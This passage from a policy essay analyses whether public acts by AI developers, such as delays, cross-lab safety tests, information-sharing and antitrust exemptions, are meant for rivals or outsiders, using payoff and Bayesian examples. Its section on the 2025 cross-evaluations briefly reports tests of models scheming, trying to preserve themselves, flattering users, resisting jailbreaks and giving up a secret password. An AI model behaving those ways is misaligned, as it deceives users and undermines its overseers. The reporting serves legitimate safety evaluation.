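Anthropic's delay is harder to explain away. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company wanted time to protect its model weights and improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend). Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, it gave up half its lead. A company with higher enmity should mind that loss more.

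But a hostile company also wants to stop rivals from stealing its weights, and a better-behaved model is a better product. Investors don't seem to have been upset. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters, reports that Anthropic's shares, on sale to the public for less than two weeks, rose about 8% in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is a poor guide to why investors bought, but it doesn't suggest they expected the delay to cost Anthropic much.

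Anthropic also adopted its own waiting period of 14 days between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research aimed at making future models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) found this almost absurdly short. Assuming that six more generations of models lead to an AI nobody can stop, he calculated that the policy would delay that AI by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

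Häggström identified a useful measure, whether or not one agrees with him about stopping. Amodei thinks the law should start with 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic will do 14 alone. The difference, 46 to 76 days, is roughly what Anthropic will not do unless its rivals have to do it too. Fourteen days is also short enough that a company with high enmity could accept it in return for good publicity.

### Did OpenAI match Anthropic or respond to the same pressure?

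Reciprocity between rivals would mean that each company restrained itself because the other did, and would abandon that restraint if the other did. The embedded evaluators are the best candidate for this kind of reciprocity. Altman responded to Anthropic's specific commitment within hours, and two months later OpenAI had agreements in place. Anthropic's example almost certainly influenced the form of OpenAI's concession.

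OpenAI's arrangement did not exactly match Anthropic's. Anthropic gave METR's staff broad access and can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf objected that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can punish them, an objection that applies to both arrangements.

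OpenAI also had reasons unrelated to Anthropic's goodwill to keep its promise. By November, Trump had published the voluntary commitments, signed by both companies, on internal controls and independent audits. Anthropic's own commitment was unconditional, so OpenAI didn't need to match it to keep Anthropic from backing out.

Amodei has described another way one company's practices spread to others. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies soon become much more interested in the practice. Anthropic is thus using recruits to warn rivals that they will lose staff if they don't change. A rival with very high enmity would respond to that warning at least as readily as a friendly one.

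Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that it could mislead. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they don't much care about, and the rival would overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

Between August and November, the companies most likely responded in parallel to shared pressure from staff, lawmakers and their own alarming incidents, with OpenAI copying one measure from Anthropic. OpenAI started first, which would be odd if its restraint had depended on Anthropic's. It would be better evidence of reciprocity if, after Congress and the public had lost interest, OpenAI adopted a 14-day waiting period and Anthropic then lengthened its own.

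METR's presence in both companies could still affect their rivalry, whatever brought it about. In June, Anthropic's offer to pause depended on someone being able to verify that others had paused. METR now has people inside two of the leading developers. It would need permission to tell one company about the other's training, but verification is less of an obstacle than it was.

### Promises that depend on rivals

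Both companies' safety policies already accounted for what rivals might do. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI said that it might adjust its own requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

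Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. It had previously promised not to train more dangerous models unless it had adequate safeguards. Time reported that, under the new version, Anthropic promised to delay development only if its leaders believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. They argued that stopping while competitors carried on would help nobody.

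Clauses like OpenAI's can deter rivals from being careless. In the payoffs from Askell and colleagues, each company earns 3 per round if both are careful and 1 if both cut corners. A company that cuts corners alone earns 4. If one company cuts corners in the first of three rounds and both do so in the other two, the first company earns 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. If both stay careful in all three rounds, it earns 9. So a company may take precautions partly because it expects its rival to retaliate if it doesn't.

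Both friendly and hostile companies could adopt a clause allowing them to relax their safety requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, because the clause makes a safety policy easier to promise. It also makes the policy only as reliable as the company's judgement of its rivals. If OpenAI wrongly concluded that a Chinese developer had released such a model, it could relax its own requirements. Anthropic might then see less reason to hold back, even though neither it nor OpenAI had become more hostile to the other.

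If every company adopted Anthropic's condition and promised to delay only when it was in front, the promise would bind at most one of them at a time. If two companies each believed that the other was ahead, it would bind neither. That could easily happen, because developers keep their best models secret.

Felstead describes a more demanding scheme that the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed. When a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers pause work on similar models until someone has dealt with the danger. In one version, each company contracts separately with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. No company would have to guess whether it was in the lead or trust what rivals said about their own models. Felstead thinks this would be easier to defend in court than a direct agreement between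 competitors, but still risky, because one company's failed test would reduce another's output.

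## Model testing and private information sharing between AI developers

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. This was more direct than using a shared auditor, as in Alaga and Schuett's pausing scheme. It was also closer to a message between rivals than the later calls for a slowdown were, because each company gave the other something it could use.

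### What the two companies showed each other

According to OpenAI (2025), its staff tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of OpenAI's own models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that Anthropic tested OpenAI's models for problems such as flattering users, trying to preserve themselves and helping people who want to do harm. Both companies tested only models that the other had already released. OpenAI used Claude through a public API, as paying software developers do, but both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models that would have interfered with the tests.

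OpenAI's results were mixed:

- The Claude models did best at obeying a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. In one test the user tried to extract a secret password, and Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored perfectly.
- Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks to make a model break its safety rules.
- In tests of whether models make things up, Claude refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused less often but made more false statements.
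- In tests of scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge, o3 and Sonnet 4 misbehaved least.

Much of the access the companies gave each other was already sold to the public. Relaxing the safeguards was a real concession, since it let a competitor see more of how a model behaves without them, but the tests may have been more useful to a rival. OpenAI's testers had developed one set of prompts by attacking OpenAI's own models. OpenAI then ran these prompts on Claude through the API, so Anthropic could presumably see which attacks OpenAI took seriously. OpenAI saw how Anthropic tests for whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", and said it found these unusual scenarios valuable.

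Other parts of the exercise were aimed at readers. The companies released their reports at the same time, as heise online's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* notes, although they had used different tests whose results could not be compared directly. One of OpenAI's stated goals was to "demonstrate how labs can collaborate", which requires an audience. OpenAI also used its report to promote GPT-5, which it had launched earlier that month. It responded to Anthropic's findings about flattery and misuse by pointing out that GPT-5 had improved on both, so the criticism did less damage than it would have done before the launch.

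Publishing still carried some risk. OpenAI published results in which Claude beat OpenAI's best models, and VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reported that o3 tested as better aligned than Claude. But each company also had some favorable results, and each could have embarrassed the other if it had felt badly treated.

A company with high enmity would probably have taken part too, because it would have learned about its own models' weaknesses, seen a competitor's methods and earned credit with governments. As with shared standards for AI agents, if the two companies gained about equally, a company would join even if it counted most of its rival's gain as a loss to itself. Showing a rival an unreleased model would have been better evidence of low enmity, because the rival could have used what it learned to prepare for the release.

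### Anthropic cuts off OpenAI's access to Claude

On 1 August 2025, after the tests but before the joint publication, news came out that Anthropic had ended OpenAI's commercial access to Claude. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reports that Anthropic had discovered OpenAI engineers using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, while testing GPT-5. An Anthropic spokesperson called this "a direct violation of our terms of service". OpenAI replied that it had used the access for benchmarking and safety improvements, and that this was standard in the industry.

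The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach* adds Wired's report that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared it with its own models in areas including coding, creative writing, and sensitive subjects such as self-harm. OpenAI called Anthropic's decision disappointing but said it respected it. Anthropic said it would keep allowing access for benchmarking and safety evaluations, but didn't make clear whether OpenAI would still qualify.

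Both explanations could be true. The same comparisons can show OpenAI that Claude handles a conversation about self-harm better and that it writes better code, and OpenAI could use the second finding to build a stronger competitor. Anthropic helped with safety tests but refused to help with GPT-5, which is roughly what a commercially minded company would do.

The cut-off is weak evidence that Anthropic was very hostile to OpenAI. A hostile company would be more eager to hinder GPT-5, but a friendly one might also enforce a contract. Unfriendly acts, like friendly ones, can also have a second audience. Anthropic's spokesperson told Wired that Claude Code had become "the go-to choice for coders everywhere" and that it was no surprise to find OpenAI's own staff using it, which both accused a rival and advertised the product.

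The joint reports that August and the dispute over Claude can both be explained without any change in how hostile the companies were to each other. Someone who saw only one of these events might have taken it as a sign that they were becoming friends or enemies.

### Warnings shared through the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that four developers announced just after the 2023 White House commitments, gives its members a more private way to communicate. In March 2025 all the members signed an agreement to exchange information on certain risks. The agreement took a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are now Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

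The agreement covers weaknesses in AI models, such as new jailbreaks; threats from people trying to break into or manipulate models; and "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine purposes for which members may use what they receive, all related to safety or security. For example, a company may use information about a rival's model to improve its own defences, but not to build a better product.

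The Forum also warns that sharing depends heavily on trust and quickly loses its value if companies fear that it will put them at a competitive disadvantage. Companies that keep sharing do not necessarily have low enmity, because the trust that matters here is confidence that the others will stick to the nine purposes. A company can have that confidence in a competitor it would hate to lose to, especially when lawyers have written down what the competitor may do.

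The three kinds of information also differ in how much they reveal about the company sharing them. A company that shares a jailbreak loses little, and may gain if others do the same. Even a company that dislikes its rivals has reason to share one, because a disaster at one AI company could damage them all, as Bhopal damaged the whole chemical industry. A warning about a dangerous capability reveals more. If a developer tells its rivals that its unreleased model can break into well-defended networks, they learn how far its work has progressed. A hostile developer would therefore be tempted to share jailbreaks but withhold warnings about capabilities.

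Outsiders can't easily tell whether this happens. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, remarked that very few details of the Forum's system were public. Members can judge much better. If Google has received several detailed and useful warnings from one member and nothing from another, it has learned something about both. The public announcement of the channel alone shows little about enmity between members, but the messages sent through it could show a good deal to the companies that receive them, and only to those companies.

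### Cooperation against Chinese competitors

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that the three companies were using the Forum to share information about Chinese firms that copied their models through distillation, which means training a new model on the outputs of a stronger one. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, a statement to a House subcommittee that June, the Forum's executive director explained that distillation can transfer a model's abilities but not its safeguards. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* cites an estimate by US authorities that distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in revenue each year.

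Some people concluded from the reports that shared danger had made the companies friendlier. *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), from the Washington research institute FDD, said that China's efforts had begun to "turn foes into friends". Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) interpreted the same news as a sign of the rivalry between the United States and China, which is a safer reading.

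The two accounts also make it unclear who was meant to hear the news. FDD described it as an announcement by the companies, while Bloomberg attributed it to people familiar with the matter. Even a leak could have served the companies, which wanted Washington to treat copying as a national security problem. Meserole's testimony cites public complaints about distillation that all three had made in February, including a letter from OpenAI to a House committee. Reports that bitter competitors had joined forces against copying would have helped their case. But they presumably pooled information to catch copiers, since a company that wanted only publicity could have just kept complaining in public.

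Under the race model's definition of enmity, companies can cooperate like this without liking each other any better. Suppose Anthropic and OpenAI each have a 40% chance of winning the race, a Chinese developer has a 20% chance, and the winner's AI will be safe whoever builds it. Anthropic gets 1 if it wins and 1 − *e* if another developer does, so its expected payoff is 1 − 0.6*e*. If the two American companies share information about copying, and this cuts the Chinese developer's chance to 10% and raises each of theirs to 45%, Anthropic's expected payoff rises by 0.05*e* to 1 − 0.55*e*. In this example, the more Anthropic minds losing to anyone, including OpenAI, the more it gains from working with OpenAI.

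Anthropic would be harder to persuade to share something that helped only OpenAI. Suppose Anthropic has a method of detecting copiers that would cut the Chinese developer's chance from 20% to 10%, raise OpenAI's from 40% to 50%, and leave Anthropic's at 40%. Let *e* now be Anthropic's enmity towards OpenAI alone and *f* its enmity towards the Chinese developer. Sharing the method changes Anthropic's expected payoff by 0.1(*f* − *e*), so Anthropic will share it if it would rather lose to OpenAI than to the Chinese developer.

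| Situation | Enmity towards OpenAI (*e*) | Enmity towards the Chinese developer (*f*) | Change in Anthropic's payoff from sharing | Does it share? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.01 | No |
| Anthropic becomes more worried about the Chinese developer | 0.9 | 1 | +0.01 | Yes |
| Anthropic becomes friendlier to OpenAI | 0.7 | 0.8 | +0.01 | Yes |

An observer sees Anthropic start to help OpenAI in both the second and third cases. This shows Anthropic now minds an OpenAI victory less than a Chinese one, but its hostility towards OpenAI may not have changed. In the second case, Anthropic would stop helping as soon as it became less worried about China.

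The companies' other behaviour fits the second case at least as well. Two months after the reports of cooperation, Reuters still described an intense rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic. American developers had also grown more worried about Chinese ones, and in September Anthropic was still pressing for tighter limits on chip sales to China.

Felstead argues instead that working together can itself reduce hostility, because it gives each company a stake in the others' safety. He may well be right. Engineers who spend a year tracking the same copiers could come to trust one another, and this might eventually make their companies less hostile. But that would be an effect of the cooperation, so it wouldn't show that hostility had already fallen when the cooperation began.

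### How antitrust law hides private contact

Developers that want to cooperate more closely face the legal risk that Amodei raised in September 2026. A year earlier, Felstead argued that the possibility of an antitrust case could deter companies from working together on safety, even if they would win. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead 2026) suggests that this fear may explain why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only released models in 2025. Perhaps it does, but a company with high enmity would have kept its unreleased models to itself anyway.

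Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, and would probably allow many joint safety projects. A statute on joint research also protects qualifying companies from triple damages if they lose in court. But the statute excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would be much more useful to companies testing models together than to companies pausing together. Federal guidelines used to describe kinds of collaboration that were unlikely to cause legal trouble, but the government withdrew them as outdated in December 2024, leaving companies with less guidance.

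OpenAI's old promise to stop competing with a leading rival and assist it illustrates the problem. Felstead thinks that if OpenAI had only stopped competing, it might have been acting alone, which is usually lawful. But the rival would presumably have had to agree to the assistance, and the two companies might then have made an illegal agreement to restrict output. Even a company that meant the promise might have hesitated to work out the details with a rival.

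American courts generally don't apply antitrust law to competitors that jointly ask the government to act, so a careful company has another reason to address the government instead of its rivals. Public statements also carry some legal risk, as the airlines found, but much of what looks like posturing for regulators could come from companies whose lawyers have told them not to talk to each other privately.

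AI developers may also share little information privately because they don't want to talk to each other. An August 2026 analysis in Just Security described antitrust fears as a central reason why developers don't collaborate more on safety, but acknowledged that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also hold them back. An outsider who sees two companies not collaborating can't easily tell which reason applies.

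Some companies do talk without an antitrust exemption, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had been doing before Chris Lehane disclosed it. Claims Journal reported his view on whether they needed a waiver, but he was not a neutral judge, because a company that has been meeting competitors has an incentive to say the meetings are legal. Still, an observer who saw no sign of talks in early September and concluded that the companies were too hostile to talk would have been wrong about both the facts and the motive.

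Other attempts to change the law suggest that companies want more freedom than Lehane's remark implied. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration called this "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors. The request is compatible with Lehane's remark, since companies can reasonably think they are already allowed to discuss safety but would need permission to slow down together.

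### The proposed exemption

Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a narrower exemption on 23 July 2026 in the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026). The Office of Sen. Adam Schiff's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026) explains that companies could share information and help each other with specified security risks, including theft and distillation of American models by adversaries. Price-fixing, boycotts and dividing up markets would remain illegal. Companies would have to prove that they qualified for the exemption, and would have to notify the Justice Department in writing before any coordinated action.

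Representative Bob Latta, who leads the effort in the House with George Whitesides, had already drafted an exemption as an addition to the annual defence bill. *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* would also protect companies that coordinate strategies to reduce the specified risks through delay. That could matter a great deal to developers that want to hold back dangerous models together, because existing law is strictest about delay.

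Reports differ on how far the exemption got. Claims Journal cited a person familiar with the matter who said Congress had folded the Schiff and Banks bill into the defence bill. Two days later, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) described only an attempt to add it. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In early December, The Washington Sun reported in *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* that Congress was still weighing what to put in the bill. Companies therefore can't yet rely on the exemption.

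Google endorsed the bill, saying in a statement released by the Office of Sen. Jim Banks (2026) that it would give the industry "clear rules of the road". The endorsement is weak evidence of how hostile Google is to its rivals, because a company can want permission to talk to them without wanting to tell them much. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI said in a statement released by the Office of Sen. Adam Schiff (2026) that once companies can coordinate without legal risk, they "lose the excuse for staying silent".

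Bayes' rule shows how much difference an exemption could make. Suppose OpenAI is 30% confident that a rival has low enmity, and the rival never contacts it about safety. Without an exemption, perhaps 80% of low-enmity companies would stay silent for fear of the law, and 90% of high-enmity ones would also stay silent. OpenAI's confidence should fall only to about 28%. With an exemption, perhaps 30% of low-enmity companies and 80% of high-enmity ones would stay silent, and OpenAI's confidence should fall to about 14%.

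A journalist who starts with the same view should react less strongly, because they don't know whether the rival has called OpenAI. If half of all such contacts stay secret, the journalist would hear of no contact from 65% of low-enmity companies and 90% of high-enmity ones, even with the exemption in force. The journalist's confidence should fall only to about 24%.

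## How to tell to whom an act is addressed

Outsiders rarely see the private messages between AI companies, so they have to judge from a public act, and from what happens around it, whether the sender meant it for rivals. Knowing whom an act was meant for doesn't settle how hostile the sender is. The airlines were clearly addressing one another with their fare proposals, but the proposals showed almost nothing about enmity.

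### Signals and indices

In 1970 the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices, which helps to sort the evidence. A signal is something people say or do so that others will draw a conclusion from it. An index is evidence of how they will behave that is too costly to fake or too much a part of what they are. According to Snyder's *Robert Jervis*, scholars now usually speak of cheap talk and costly signals instead.

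The two pairs of terms don't match exactly. A promise with a heavy penalty for breaking it is costly, but the sender still chose it with an audience in mind. An index may cost nothing extra. For example, a company orders chips to train models, and a rival that learns the size of the order learns something about the company's plans that it wouldn't find in a press release. Economists would call both the order and the press release signals, and CSET points out that not all signals are intentional.

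People also disagree about what counts as an index. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of unrest in an adversary's cities. Nobody would suspect the adversary of staging it, but officials will see it as a warning of aggression only if they believe that governments start wars to distract their citizens. Similarly, a large chip order is a good index of how fast a company intends to go, but it is an index of hostility only to someone who thinks that companies race because they are hostile. A large enough market can make friendly companies race too.

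### What the message contains

A sender has little reason to publish details that outsiders can't use, unless it wants rivals to have them. The airlines' footnote codes are the clearest case, because travel agents' screens didn't show them. Anne Bingaman, the assistant attorney general, said in a statement quoted by the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the airlines' exchanges were "just as direct and detailed" as those that conspirators hold over the telephone or in hotel rooms. But observers can underestimate what outsiders can use. A long appendix of test results may seem meant for other laboratories when the company wrote it for specialists at a regulator or an insurer.

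Terms that depend on what rivals do also suggest that a message is meant for them, since only they can meet the condition. For example, the Soviet test halt was due to end unless the United States joined it. But a sender can also choose a condition because it expects nobody to meet it. In June 2026, Anthropic offered to pause if others verifiably paused, which committed the company to nothing until someone found a way to verify a pause.

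Private contact before publication suggests that the sender wanted rivals to understand the act or help shape it. Demis Hassabis briefed the heads of other labs for months before he proposed a standards body. But companies can also talk to one another about what to tell the government. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped write the July 2026 employee petition, which staff at several rivals signed. Sam Altman told reporters this at the Capitol, and added that he had discussed the need to slow down with White House officials. Despite this private contact, the petition was a request to Washington. A lack of known contact is even harder to interpret, because antitrust lawyers may have advised companies not to talk to their rivals.

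### What the sender gives up

A company that only wants approval from outsiders will look for an act that pleases them without helping its competitors. If it accepts exposure that a rival could exploit, as Gorbachev did when he withdrew tanks from Eastern Europe, the rival's reaction probably matters to it. Exposure is also one of the few features that give direct evidence of whether the sender is hostile, because a hostile sender has more to lose from it. But this inference can fail. When OpenAI published its early research, Google could copy the work, but openness attracted recruits whom OpenAI valued more than secrecy. An observer should therefore subtract whatever the sender gained from outsiders by exposing itself before drawing any conclusion from the exposure.

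An act is more likely to be meant for a rival if the rival can check it for itself. A rival that is about to take a risk wants to do so, while a voter or customer may be satisfied with an announcement. The American seismic stations in Kazakhstan made such checking possible, although a campaign in Congress also drew arguments from them. Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making commitments on pacing verifiable. But METR's staff inside Anthropic do not work for rivals such as OpenAI, which have to rely on what the staff are allowed and willing to publish. An act can also be easy for rivals to check by accident, as when airlines could see each other's fares because travel agents needed them.

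### Timing, persistence and response

An act meant for rivals should tend to follow their moves, while one meant for regulators or the public should tend to follow elections, hearings and scandals. American Airlines withdrew its cheap Atlanta fares as soon as Delta had done what American wanted, and that timing is hard to explain by anything travellers did.

Timing is much less useful when many relevant events happen close together. On 2 June 2026, an executive order asked AI companies to submit models voluntarily for safety testing 30 days before release, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Two days later, Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a global way to pause. The dates alone don't show that the order prompted the call, since a company is unlikely to write and approve a long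 essay on recursive self-improvement in two days. Anthropic may have known that the order was coming, or the dates may be unrelated.

Persistence is better evidence, because a company that acted to impress outsiders should stop once outsiders no longer reward it. The airlines' advance fare notices, for example, outlasted the regulator's requirement for them. But some practices survive out of habit, or because a contract requires them or a customer wants them. Sincere practices can also end. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, warned that AI companies' voluntary sharing of information with the government would probably be insufficient as transparency became more burdensome (CNAS (2025)). A company that stops sharing for that reason may still have been sincere when it started.

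If a rival changes its behaviour after a message, the message probably reached it. Delta changed its fares, and OpenAI agreed to take in outside evaluators within hours of Anthropic's commitment. But the response also depends on the rival, and the United States went on testing nuclear weapons throughout a moratorium that was partly aimed at it. Two rivals may also do the same thing because the same senators are pressing both.

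### The tests applied to the six cases

The table takes one act from each case.

| Test | Airlines' fare notices | Soviet test moratorium | OpenAI's promise to stop competing | White House commitments of 2026 | Amodei's September essay | OpenAI and Anthropic's tests of each other's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content useful only to rivals | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Terms that depend on rivals' conduct | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
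| Private contact with rivals before publication | None known outside the database | Unclear | None known | Among three of the six companies | Yes | Yes |
| Exposure that a rival could exploit | Little | Some | None unless triggered | Little | Little | Some |
| Verification by the rival | Yes | Partly, and better with the seismic stations | Hardly | No | No, only by evaluators | Yes |
| Timing that follows rivals' moves | Yes | Not at the start | No sign of it | No | Mixed | Unclear |
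| Persistence after outside attention fades | Yes | Untested | Apparently not | Too early to tell | Too early to tell | Unclear |
| Change in the rival's behaviour | Yes | No | None known | None known | Yes, on evaluators | None known |

The fare notices have the best results in the table and are its least friendly messages. Their one poor result is on exposure, which is also the most informative test of enmity.

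An American official who judged the Soviet nuclear test moratorium only by its start date, the anniversary of Hiroshima, would have called it propaganda. But its terms, and the seismic stations that followed, suggest that it was also addressed to Washington. By contrast, OpenAI's promise to stop competing is worded as if for a rival, but a rival could hardly check it, and OpenAI risked nothing until another developer was close to building AGI first.

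The White House commitments fail nearly every test for a signal aimed at rivals. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists internal controls, audits and board oversight, none of which gives a rival anything to inspect. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, Mark Zuckerberg, one of the signatories, spoke at the event about the need to build public confidence, which comes close to naming the public as the audience.

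### Combining several features

Counting the "yes" entries would give every feature the same weight and count related features twice.

The likelihood ratio for enmity compares friendly senders with hostile ones. We can use the same arithmetic for audiences by comparing acts meant at least partly for rivals with acts meant only for outsiders. Suppose companies meant 200 of 1,000 joint statements at least partly for rivals and the other 800 only for outsiders. Suppose also that terms depending on rivals' conduct appear in 60% of the first group and 20% of the second, a ratio of 3, and that private contact comes before 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, a ratio of 2.

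Multiplying the ratios for conditional terms and private contact overstates the evidence, because companies usually have to talk to one another to draft conditional terms, whoever the audience is. The product is 6, which would raise the probability that a statement with both features was meant for rivals from 20% to 60%. Suppose that private contact preceded 90% of the statements with conditional terms that were meant for rivals and 75% of those meant only for outsiders. Then 108 of the 200 statements to rivals have both features, as do 120 of the 800 to outsiders, so the probability is 108 out of 228, or about 47%. Once an observer has seen the conditional terms, learning of private contact multiplies the odds by only 1.2.

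Evidence from an unrelated source is worth much more. Suppose the companies are still keeping to the statement two years later, when Congress has forgotten it. If this happens with half of statements to rivals and a tenth of the others, whatever their terms, the likelihood ratio is 5.

| Features observed | Probability if treated as independent | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional terms | 43% | 43% |
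| Conditional terms and private contact | 60% | 47% |
| Conditional terms and persistence | 79% | 79% |
| All three | 88% | 82% |

Private contact adds very little in either case, and an investigator with limited time would do better to wait and see whether the practice lasts.

After judging whom a statement addresses, an observer must still estimate the sender's enmity. Suppose half of the companies that address such statements to rivals have low enmity, compared with 32% of those that address only outsiders. An observer who is 82% sure that a statement was meant for rivals should be about 47% confident that the sender has low enmity (0.82 × 50% + 0.18 × 32%). Complete certainty that it was meant for rivals would raise this only to 50%.

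### Designs for research

Researchers could compare conduct before and after an outside audience loses interest. *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?* (Miller 2010) used a similar design. It compared parts of the airline market that the lawsuit was more and less likely to affect, and found that prices fell in response to the investigation. This comparison helps separate the investigation's effect from that of fuel prices or a recession, which could have moved fares everywhere.

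The change of American administration in January 2025 offers such a break for AI. In his first month, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, and his administration showed much less interest in safety until April 2026, when Anthropic disclosed what its Claude Mythos model could do to other people's software. According to Axios, the disclosure pushed the administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. A researcher would therefore have about 15 months to study.

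In that period, companies should have kept fewer of the promises that only the federal government cared about, while continuing the practices that rivals relied on. Suppose they kept 60% of each kind in 2024, but by early 2026 kept 35% of the first and 55% of the second. The first would have fallen by 25 percentage points and the second by 5. The 20-point difference would be an estimate of how much federal attention had contributed to companies keeping the first kind.

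Two acts from the quiet period may have been addressed to rivals. The members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information in March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. Neither act was likely to win much favor with the White House. But the Forum's agreement had taken a year to negotiate, so the companies began it under an earlier administration that did care about such agreements. Customers, recruits and European regulators were also still watching. Competition grew fiercer over the same months too, which could make a company drop a promise it had sincerely made to a rival.

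Another approach is to code texts, as Aryal and colleagues did with airlines' earnings calls. Researchers could mark every public statement by an AI developer for the features in the table, such as conditions on rivals' conduct or details that outsiders couldn't use, and then see whether rivals' behaviour changed. They could also copy the airline study's checks. Aryal and colleagues read the transcripts themselves, a research assistant coded all of them independently, and a program coded them automatically. The assistant also looked for calls in which institutional investors were the first to mention capacity discipline and found only three, so the executives were not just answering those investors' questions.

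Aryal and colleagues also checked whether airlines' talk in one month predicted how many seats they offered the month before, as it might if airlines cut seats first and described the cuts afterwards. Seats were about 0.7% higher in the month before such talk. The researchers found this reassuring, and it does count against that explanation, although a strict version of the check would require no difference at all.

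The airline data had 841,991 observations, each covering one airline on one route in one month. There are perhaps half a dozen leading AI developers, and their markets don't divide into routes. Researchers might use product lines instead, because two companies that compete closely in programming tools may barely compete in drug discovery. The sample would still be small, and a few chief executives would write most of the interesting texts.

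Internal documents released in litigation are the closest thing to a direct record of an act's purpose, because people usually write to colleagues without expecting outsiders to read it. A researcher could also use them to check how reliable the tests are, by rating a set of public acts on the features in the table, then reading the internal emails and counting how often the ratings identified the right audience. That would replace invented likelihood ratios, like those in the worked example, with measured ones.

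However, lawsuits reveal most about companies that have quarrelled, and each side publishes the passages that help it, so the sample isn't random. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review advise firms whose actions parallel their competitors' to document the legitimate business reasons for those actions and for their timing. This is sensible advice, but it means that some internal memos are now written partly for a judge to read. Documents written before anyone expected a lawsuit are therefore better evidence.

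Finally, researchers could track rivals' spending and release dates. If OpenAI believed that Anthropic was holding back, it might wait longer between models. Suppose the gap between OpenAI's major releases grew from 60 days to 90 after Anthropic announced a delay, while the gap at a developer that competes with neither grew from 60 to 80. Only 10 of OpenAI's 30 extra days would look like a response to Anthropic. Companies choose release dates partly for publicity, so the dates on which they begin training would be better evidence, but they seldom reveal them. Spending on data centres is easier to see but changes much more slowly, because companies commit to it years ahead.

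### Objections to the tests

Most public acts have several audiences, which is a serious objection to asking whom an act was for. For example, Amodei asks recruits to pass a message on to the companies they turned down, so the same practice attracts recruits and puts pressure on rivals. He reports that a similar effect sometimes occurs with customers and the media.

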